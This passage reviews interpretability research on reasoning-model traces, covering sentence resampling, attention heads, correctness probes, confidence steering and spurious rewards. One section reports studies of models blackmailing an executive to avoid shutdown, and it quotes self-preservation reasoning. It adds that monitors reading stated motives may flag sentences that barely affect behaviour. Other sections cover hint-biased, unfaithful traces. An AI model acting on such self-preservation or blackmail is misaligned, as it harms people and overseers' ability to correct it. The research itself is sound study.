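The replacement sentence often means the same as the original, in which case the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only replacements with a different meaning. They used a small model to turn the sentences into vectors and treated a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median.

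Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, 19 and 20, and the rollouts come out like this:

| Sentence at the chosen position | Rollouts | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Replacement with a different meaning | 50 | 40% | 60% |
| Replacement with the same meaning | 50 | 80% | 20% |

The importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. Without the filter, the replacements would average 60% and 40%, and the importance would fall to about 0.08. The measure does not depend on which answer is correct, so a sentence that leads the model into an error can score as highly as one that corrects one.

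### Plans and doubts mattered more than calculations

Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had higher average importance than those that calculated or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the resampling on the Llama-8B distill with the same ten problems.

The filter may exaggerate the difference. Two calculations that reach different results can have almost the same wording, so a sentence-similarity model might treat them as equivalent and discard the replacements that would change the answer. Calculations produced fewer different replacements than plans or doubts did, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

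In one example, choosing a different method improved the model's chance of answering correctly much more than expressing doubt did. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer started falling at sentence 6 and did not recover at sentence 12, where the model writes "But wait" and says it should check. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point shows none of this increase.

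Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one:

effect of S on a later sentence = P(later sentence appears, S kept) − P(later sentence appears, S replaced)

A sentence counts as appearing in a rollout if the rollout contains a similar enough sentence. In a trace about how many more 4s than 8s appear in a book's page numbers, the model got a difference of 89 and remarked that this seemed large. The remark raised the probability of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. The model had counted one 4 too few, and its answer was still wrong after these checks.

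A doubt can therefore greatly change the text that follows without affecting the answer. According to Hu and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found that reflection mostly confirms an answer the model has already given. This is compatible with the high average for uncertainty, since a few doubts that lead to a new approach could raise it. The model was also often wrong on the ten problems, which gave a new approach more opportunity to affect the answer.

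### Attention to important sentences

Resampling shows that a sentence matters but not how the model uses it, so Bogdan and colleagues examined the attention heads. For each of the distill's 1,920 heads, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from all sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. The team identified receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

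The receiver heads attended mostly to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, although the correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads had somewhat larger effects on later sentences in the resampling experiment, but the correlation was only 0.22.

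To test whether the model depends on its receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them on 32 problems where its normal accuracy was 64.1%. Disabling 128 made no significant difference. Disabling 512, more than a quarter of all the heads, reduced accuracy to 27.7%, while disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. The receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but a gap of about ten points after disabling so many heads doesn't suggest a small circuit like the one in GPT-2 small.

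The distill's receiver heads also concentrated their attention more than those of the Qwen-14B base model, with the top sentences receiving up to 1.8 times as much. The Llama distill and its base model did not show this difference, so it may not be a general effect of reasoning training.

In a third method, which tests the connection directly, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. In the base-16 problem, this linked the decision to check the first answer with two later sentences, the one that reports 19 and the one that finally attributes the discrepancy to the leading zero. Across the 20 traces, these links correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

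Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, as strong steering can do. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises another problem with the method, which measures changes in the whole distribution of possible next tokens rather than in the probability of the sentence the model wrote. A large score may therefore reflect changes only in the probabilities of tokens the model did not write.

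### Why editing a trace by hand can mislead

A simpler experiment is to write a new sentence into the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this with choosing a sentence from the model's own samples. They studied what leads R1, two Qwen models and a Llama-based model from NVIDIA to blackmail an executive in a test scenario from Anthropic. In the scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

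Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into a model's reasoning trace. They wrote some themselves and took others from another model or from a different trace by the same model. They also sampled sentences by having the model continue the trace many times from the chosen point and keeping continuations whose next sentence had the desired meaning. The inserted sentences had effects close to zero on average, while the sampled ones had much larger effects, and some of them eliminated blackmail entirely.

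Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and after each insertion, and ran the same test on mathematics problems:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
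| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as sampled ones, but they had little effect on the outcome. The model may have returned to its original plan later. Macar and colleagues explain in March 2026 slides that models can treat inserted text as irrelevant or as something they would not have written, and then ignore or overwrite it.

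The sampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. A handwritten sentence might be only "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a sampled one contains an objection to the idea the model has just proposed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often, so editing by hand is not always worse.

Replacing a sentence with a sampled alternative can still understate its importance, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. Their revised importance measure keeps the earlier formula but counts only rollouts in which nothing similar appears later.

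Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them changed the final decision very little (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A monitor that searches traces for stated motives could therefore flag sentences with almost no influence on what the model does.

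The revised measure partly selects for the outcome it is meant to explain, which makes the result for plans less surprising. It selects traces that never mention threatening the executive again, and in those traces the model has probably decided on something else. This problem is less serious for self-preservation, where even removing it completely made little difference.

### How a hint acts through the trace

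*Thought Branches* also tests traces that omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave the Qwen-14B distill multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each they found a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

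They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model only the first few sentences of the hinted trace, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with longer openings. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Hinted traces also contained "Wait" 30% less often.

This result is very good evidence that the text itself affects the answer. The model computes its activations afresh from the prompt and the transplanted sentences, so nothing else from the hinted run can carry over. The last sentences are less informative than the earlier ones because the trace may already state the answer by then.

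It also shows that a trace can influence an answer without faithfully explaining it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning": a hint biases many of the model's small choices about what to recall or recheck. They argue that the reasoning is real but biased, since most hints don't change the answer.

Another experiment applied resampling to hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B. Nearly every trace containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, but writing that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Writing a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate made the model up to 7.5 percentage points more likely to answer yes. For one CV, writing that the candidate was bilingual made a yes 5.9 points less likely.

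### From the reasoning to the final answer

R1 distills could in principle ignore the trace when they write their final answer. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this last step in the Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B distills.

They first compared normal responses with ones where they had inserted a short statement that the model had finished thinking. When the most probable token was chosen at each step, the Llama distill's accuracy on MATH-500 was 94.1% with reasoning and 77.5% without it. The corresponding scores were 95.4% and 84.8% for Qwen-7B, and 95.6% and 86.8% for Qwen-1.5B. These scores exclude problems where either response was incomplete or badly formatted, and those problems are probably harder than average. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the model could still do some reasoning in the answer.

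Zhang and colleagues then identified ten "reasoning-focus heads" in each model, the heads that attended most to the reasoning while the model wrote the answer. Most were in the middle layers (8–16 in the Llama distill, 14–22 in Qwen-7B and 12–20 in Qwen-1.5B). They differ from receiver heads, which Bogdan and colleagues selected for attention within the trace. As the answer progresses, the attention of the reasoning-focus heads moves through the trace in order, often stopping near "wait" or "alternatively", where one solution ends and a check begins. The model seems to follow its earlier solution as it writes the answer.

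One of these heads helped locate an error. The Qwen-1.5B distill had to simplify an expression to 6r² − 4r − 24, but it dropped the −24 after writing that the constant was zero. As it wrote this, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is zero and can be ignored, which suggests that the model confused the two terms. The head also attended to the −24, so the correct information was available.

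To test for a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon or a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They ran the model on both and copied activations from one run into the other. They had 59 usable pairs for the Llama distill, 67 for Qwen-7B and 22 for Qwen-1.5B. The effect was

normalised effect = (d_patched − d_original) / (d_source − d_original)

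where d is the score for one answer minus the score for the other. The original run receives the activations and the source run supplies them. A value of 0 means that copying the activations changed nothing, and 1 means that the model preferred the other answer as strongly as in the source run.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the answer flipped. In their main example, copying the activations at one reasoning token produced an effect of up to about 0.5. If d is +4 in one run and −4 in the other, an effect of 0.5 brings d to zero, which makes the two answers equally likely. The abstract's claim that such changes "reliably alter" answers is therefore stronger than this example supports.

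The changed token was also the answer itself, in the sentence that concludes the reasoning. The experiment shows that the model uses its stated conclusion when it writes the answer, but it can't show whether the earlier steps mattered. The mechanism resembles the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. The effect of the reasoning token fades in the middle layers, at about the depth where the effect of the final answer tokens begins, as if attention heads there were copying the conclusion forward.

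### Does the written trace drive the answer?

The written reasoning in these models often affects the answer, but unevenly. The transplanted hints show that earlier text can shift the answer, and the activation experiment shows that the model draws on its conclusion at the end. Most individual sentences may still have little effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) finds that only a small subset of steps causally influences the final prediction, often mixed in with "decorative" ones, although it describes its measure as approximate. The model may also settle some answers internally before writing them, which probes could help test.

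The evidence is narrow. *Thought Anchors* rests on ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, since no single sentence could score highly on a problem that the model almost always solves. *Thought Branches* extends the method to larger models and other kinds of decision, but mostly within a few specific prompts. Later work often uses the same kinds of model and task. For example, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which compares each step's apparent importance with its actual importance, uses Qwen3 models and six mathematics datasets.

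Resampling doesn't require access to activations, so researchers can apply it to models too large for most interpretability work, as long as they can see the full trace and make the model continue from partway through it. The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations.

Testing one sentence at a time also misses steps that can substitute for each other. If two sentences each lead to the right method, removing either one may change nothing, so both will look unimportant. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposes AttriCoT, which fits a causal model to intervention results and can also use interventions other than single-sentence tests.

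## When a reasoning model revises its answer and when it stops

Resampling shows which sentences change an answer, but not whether the model had settled on the answer before it wrote them. Probes can test this. If a probe can detect early in a trace that an answer is right, or predict what the final answer will be, much of the model's later checking may be unnecessary.

### Probes for correct answers

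In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied QwQ-32B and five R1 distills with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that found the reasoning-focus heads.) They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer each piece reached and compare it with the true answer. They trained a probe to predict whether that answer was right from the final layer's activation at the end of the piece. A linear probe was often enough.

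| Benchmark | Probe accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76–91% |
| MATH | 80–89% |
| AIME 2025 | 75–91% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 62–78% |

These accuracies overstate how well some of the probes work. The probe for QwQ-32B scored 83% on GSM8K by predicting that almost every answer was correct. The probe for the Llama-8B distill scored 85% on AIME, but its other reported scores imply that only about 12% of the answers in that test were right, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 88%.

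A fairer measure is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the Llama-8B distill, this was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on KnowLogic. The activations clearly contain information about correctness, at least in mathematics. But when a probe trained on MATH was applied to AIME, its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 28 percentage points on average.

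Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to end traces early. On MATH, they stopped the Llama-8B distill at the first answer to which the probe gave at least an 85% probability of being right. This cut token use by about 24%, with accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6% for full traces. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently.

The experiment supports the first half of that claim better than the second. The probe learned from thousands of labelled answers, and it read the final layer, whose output the model uses only to choose the next token. The result doesn't show that this information reaches the later steps that would have to use it.

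A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, did much worse on MATH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal, but the Instruct model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the distilled model's probe.

### Reading the final answer before the trace ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied ways to predict a model's final answer, whether right or wrong, before it finishes reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions to the full-sized R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and four Qwen distills. At each point in a trace, they compared a probe's prediction with the answer the model gave if they cut the trace off and made it answer immediately. They also compared it with the prediction of a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far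 and could decline to guess.

On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark, a linear probe that read one token at a time predicted the answer R1 would give 32% of the time, averaged over all positions in the traces. This was little better than the 28% from a probe trained on random labels. A probe that learned which earlier tokens to combine reached 88%. R1's activations therefore contain the answer before R1 gives it, but not at every token.

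On the easier MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify which option the model favoured. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, both started out much less accurate and improved gradually, along with the monitor. The R1 probe's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond averaged only 68%.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise during a trace. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss, at 0.435 and 0.227. The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, which may have made them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern.

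The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but writes as if it were still working out the answer. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, R1 was asked about Python 3 but first favoured the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

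"Performative" is a strong word for this evidence. The monitor had instructions not to guess until the text favoured an option, so it was bound to lag at the start of any trace. A model that is 90% confident also has some reason to check its answer.

Revision was less common in confident traces. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a new insight made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the rest. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is much stronger than this roughly twofold difference supports.

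It was less clear whether R1 tended to reconsider soon after the probe's prediction changed. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended on how many steps after the change were counted.

### How often models propose the same answer

These correlations can't show whether low confidence causes a model to revise. To test that, researchers have to change the confidence. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues did so in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using Qwen3-32B, the Qwen-32B distill of R1 and Olmo 3 32B Think, a fully open model from Ai2. (Two of the three therefore come from the Qwen family.)

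They focused on answer proposals, sentences that state an answer at a point where the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is 12" counts as one, but "maybe the answer is 12" does not. They used a language model to find the proposals in about 9,400 traces from five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Proposals per trace with one answer | Proposals per trace overall |
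|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| R1 distill, Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 5.7 |

According to the abstract, about 87% of traces contain only one unique answer. These traces propose that answer about 6.4 times on average across the three models. The abstract gives their average as about eight, but that figure covers all traces, including those where the model changed its answer.

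Some of this repetition may be worthwhile, since a check that confirmed the answer could have found an error instead. The counts also leave out traces that hit the length limit before finishing, in which the model may have revised its answer more often.

### Extracting a confidence direction

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities of the ten digits. The stated confidence is their weighted average:

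confidence = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives 9 a probability of 30%, 8 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 10%, its stated confidence is 8.0. They then divided the proposals at the median and took a difference in means between 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence ones:

v = (1/100) Σ h(p) − (1/100) Σ h(q)

Here p runs over the high-confidence proposals, q runs over the low-confidence ones, and h is the activation at the last token of the added question. Directions from the five benchmarks were similar within each model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

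For comparison, they computed a commitment direction, the average activation at the last proposal in a trace minus the average at earlier ones. This resembles the directions that Venhoff and Ward fitted to backtracking itself. They then steered with both directions at a single token. The table shows the effect on stated confidence and on the probability that the next word is a word like "Wait" or "But".

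| Model | Direction | Backtracking word, in percentage points (added / subtracted) | Stated confidence, 0–9 scale (added / subtracted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | confidence | −22 / +36 | +1.2 / −3.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | commitment | −30 / +26 | +0.6 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | confidence | −22 / +42 | +1.0 / −3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | commitment | −24 / +40 | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| R1 distill, Qwen-32B | confidence | −34 / +40 | +0.9 / −5.2 |
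| R1 distill, Qwen-32B | commitment | −38 / +43 | +0.3 / −0.3 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although it was derived from answers to a question about confidence. The confidence direction lowered stated confidence much more than it raised it, because many proposals were already rated near the top of the scale.

Models tend to be more confident later in a trace, so the direction might only represent position in the trace. Cheng and colleagues computed a new version of the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the direction's effect on backtracking.

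### Why the reverse transfer fails

The commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. If confidence and readiness to stop were the same quantity inside the model, either direction should have changed both. The asymmetry suggests that confidence is one input to the decision to stop, and that a direction can affect the decision without affecting the model's assessment of its answer.

Other results fit this explanation. The confidence direction affected backtracking most in the middle layers, while the commitment direction kept its effect through the last layers. Under the logit lens, Olmo's confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. Its commitment direction corresponds to the start of the tag that closes the reasoning at one end and to words such as "However" and "Therefore" at the other. So the commitment direction seems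 to act partly by promoting or suppressing particular words, which would not change a confidence score.

The test is incomplete, though, because the researchers steered stated confidence at the last token of the confidence question, after the model had already processed the proposal. Adding the commitment direction at the proposal and then asking the confidence question would show whether a decision to stop affects confidence later.

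### Stated confidence rarely predicts stopping

Without steering, stated confidence was only weakly related to whether a proposal was the last one. The rank correlation was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within individual traces. Both were well below the highest possible value, which was about 0.57 to 0.59 rather than 1 because most proposals are not final. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation over all proposals was 0.01.

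High confidence may be enough to make a reasoning model stop, but models sometimes stop without it. Cheng and colleagues describe traces in which the model remarks on how long it has spent and settles for the answer it has.

They also measured how far each activation lay along the confidence direction. On a test set with equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, this measure correlated with stopping at 0.64 in Qwen3-32B and 0.49 in Olmo, considerably more strongly than stated confidence did. The correlation was zero in the R1 distill, even though steering with the direction worked as well there as in the other models. In all three models, the measure correlated with the probability of a backtracking word.

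In the distill, a direction can control a behaviour without showing when it normally occurs, much like the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in base Llama. Cheng and colleagues note that Qwen3 and Olmo, unlike the distill, had reinforcement learning, and propose testing whether this training strengthens the link between confidence and stopping. Comparing these three models can't establish that it does, because they differ in many other ways.

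### Shorter and longer traces

Steering at one token directly changes only the next word. In a more realistic test, Cheng and colleagues kept steering while the model continued from a proposal in the middle of a trace. Averaged over the three models, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens and 4.2 proposals, while subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because they chose steering strengths that kept it close to its normal level.

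In a real application, developers can't rely on knowing where the proposals will be, so the researchers also steered weakly from the start of the trace or from the 5,000th token onwards.

| Model | From the start: length | From the start: accuracy | After 5,000 tokens: length | After 5,000 tokens: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
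| R1 distill, Qwen-32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% when steering was applied from the start, but only to 79.2% when it was delayed by 5,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model skip useful backtracking at important steps. That is plausible, but with 30 problems and four traces each, the larger drop is only about six traces. Delaying steering made the distilled model's AIME result worse.

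When the researchers added a sentence in which the model said it was confident, the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens also rose, by about 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as with steering at a single token. A neutral sentence that only repeated the answer produced 39% to 67% of that increase, so some of the effect may come from repetition, which is common just before a model stops.

### Early revisions and late clusters

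Making fewer revisions helps only if the model drops the unhelpful ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) looked for a difference in timing. They generated 6,000 traces with Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The same model, with thinking turned off, then gave each line a backtracking score from 0 to 100. They counted backtracks no more than 500 words apart as a cluster.

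Correct traces often contained backtracking too, and it started earlier than in wrong ones. When lines scoring at least 50 or 60 were counted as backtracking, between 77% and 84% of correct traces contained at least one backtrack, compared with about 98% of wrong ones. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones.

The difference was larger near the end of the trace. In the last twentieth of each trace on the 2024 problems, about 1.7% of lines were backtracks when the trace was correct, compared with almost 10% when it was wrong. Correct traces averaged about 1.2 clusters and wrong ones about 4. Wrong traces had more clusters in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks, though the difference was small on GPQA-Diamond.

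These averages combine easy and hard problems. A hard problem can lead to both repeated revisions and a wrong answer, so late clusters may result from difficulty rather than cause errors. The scores also come from a model, with no human standard to check them against.

Early backtracking barely predicted failure. At 2,000 words, a filter based on the backtracking so far discarded 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 ones. Accuracy among the remaining traces was 73.5% and 64.5%, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for all traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report a large gain at this point, but they compare the filter with a fixed limit of 2,000 words, which performs very poorly. By 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words did slightly better.

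### The effect of the opening word

Some backtracking may have little to do with confidence. The distilled models backtrack more after an opening such as "Okay", and *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* attributes this to their training data, which mixed R1's long, self-checking traces with direct answers from DeepSeek-V3. The data did not indicate why a question received one style or the other, so the models may have learned to follow superficial cues such as the opening word.

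The paper tested this on questions that need very different amounts of checking. On simple questions about capital cities, the distills tended to reason at length by default, and opening with "To" gave shorter traces and better answers. On arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems, such as adding 6 and 3 in base 7, they tended to answer too directly, and opening with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. In both cases, the models could reason in a more suitable way but did not do so by default.

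Nearly all of R1's English traces begin with "Okay", so the distills may have learned to follow that word with long, self-checking reasoning. Experiments that compare how often distills backtrack on different questions should keep the opening word the same. Otherwise, a difference in style could be mistaken for a difference in confidence.

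## Results that belong to one model family

The R1 distills' sensitivity to their opening word may not carry over to reasoning models trained differently. An experiment's outcome can also depend on the model family. In 2025, for example, a training method that should not have worked improved Qwen models but failed on most others.

### Random and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards a model only when its final answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with less and less informative ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from which DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter distill, using the group-comparison algorithm behind R1-Zero. Only the reward differed between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

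| Reward | A response earns it if | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | +13.8 |

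The wrong-answer reward could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. To earn it, a response also had to reach a readable answer. The random reward carried no information, yet it produced almost three-quarters as much gain as correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Ai2's two OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed informative rewards to improve. Models outside the Qwen family mostly stayed the same or got worse with random, wrong-answer or format rewards.

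The same pattern appeared when the team tested two training methods published by other researchers. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote on the test questions, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other models. The original studies had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen.

### Reasoning in Python without running it

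Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that distinguished Qwen2.5-Math from the other models before training. They found that 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. The model wrote a program and then predicted its output. In one example, it wrote 10.816653826391969 as the program's output for the distance between two points and correctly gave the answer as 3√13.

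The team also forced every model to begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
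| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

*Spurious Rewards* gives the no-code accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only the lower figure fits the overall score. The forced opening is the better evidence, since a model might choose code for easier problems. Forcing the opening helped both mathematics models without any training and hurt Llama badly.

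Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that used code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the model's net gain came from problems where it switched from ordinary language to code. Shao and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brought out a useful strategy the model had learned in pretraining.

Qwen2.5-7B wrote code even more often than the mathematics model but was worse at it, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems where it stopped using code. The two models therefore improved by changing in opposite directions, so the code result applies to Qwen2.5-Math, not to Qwen models in general.

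Code reasoning also doesn't explain all of the mathematics model's gains. When the team gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the improvement disappeared, as expected. But when the team restricted the wrong-answer reward in the same way, it still raised the MATH-500 score by as much as before, though it helped less on harder benchmarks. The team suggests that training also reduced repetition, and presents code reasoning as a case study rather than a full explanation.

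### How random rewards can push in one direction

With random rewards, a token is as likely to be in a rewarded response as in a penalised one, so the changes should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to clipping, the rule that limits how much the model can change in one step. The rule compares a token's new probability with its old one:

ratio = new probability / old probability

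If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, the algorithm applies only penalties to a token whose ratio is above 1.2, and only rewards to one whose ratio is below 0.8. Updates outside the limits therefore push the token back towards its old probability.

A token with an old probability of 0.4 has limits at 0.32 and 0.48. It can cross either one, so the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. A token at 0.9 has limits at 0.72 and 1.08. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore tend to make a model's most likely tokens even more likely, which raises accuracy if those tokens usually begin a good solution.

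To test whether clipping explained the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues removed it in three different ways. Random rewards then gave no dependable improvement, although some runs reached high scores by chance. In 2025 they still left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

### Verification and backtracking before training

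Model families can also respond differently to *correct* rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs search and planning but little mathematical knowledge.

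The Qwen and Llama base models started with similarly low scores and had identical training for 250 steps. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. A larger Llama didn't close the gap, as Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these behaviors than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

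The team then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen combinations of the four habits, and fine-tuned the models on them before repeating the reinforcement learning. When these solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

Two controls make this persuasive. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder tokens as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer responses alone were not enough. Fine-tuning on solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones, so Llama did not simply learn the answers from Claude.

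When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts ("which is too high") and just tried one solution after another. A count of "wait" or of explicit checks would show a loss of verification, even though the model was still testing its answers against the target.

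Fine-tuning on Countdown solutions could have taught Llama a skill that only works in that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages, filtered to contain more of the four habits. This training also let Llama match Qwen's improvement.

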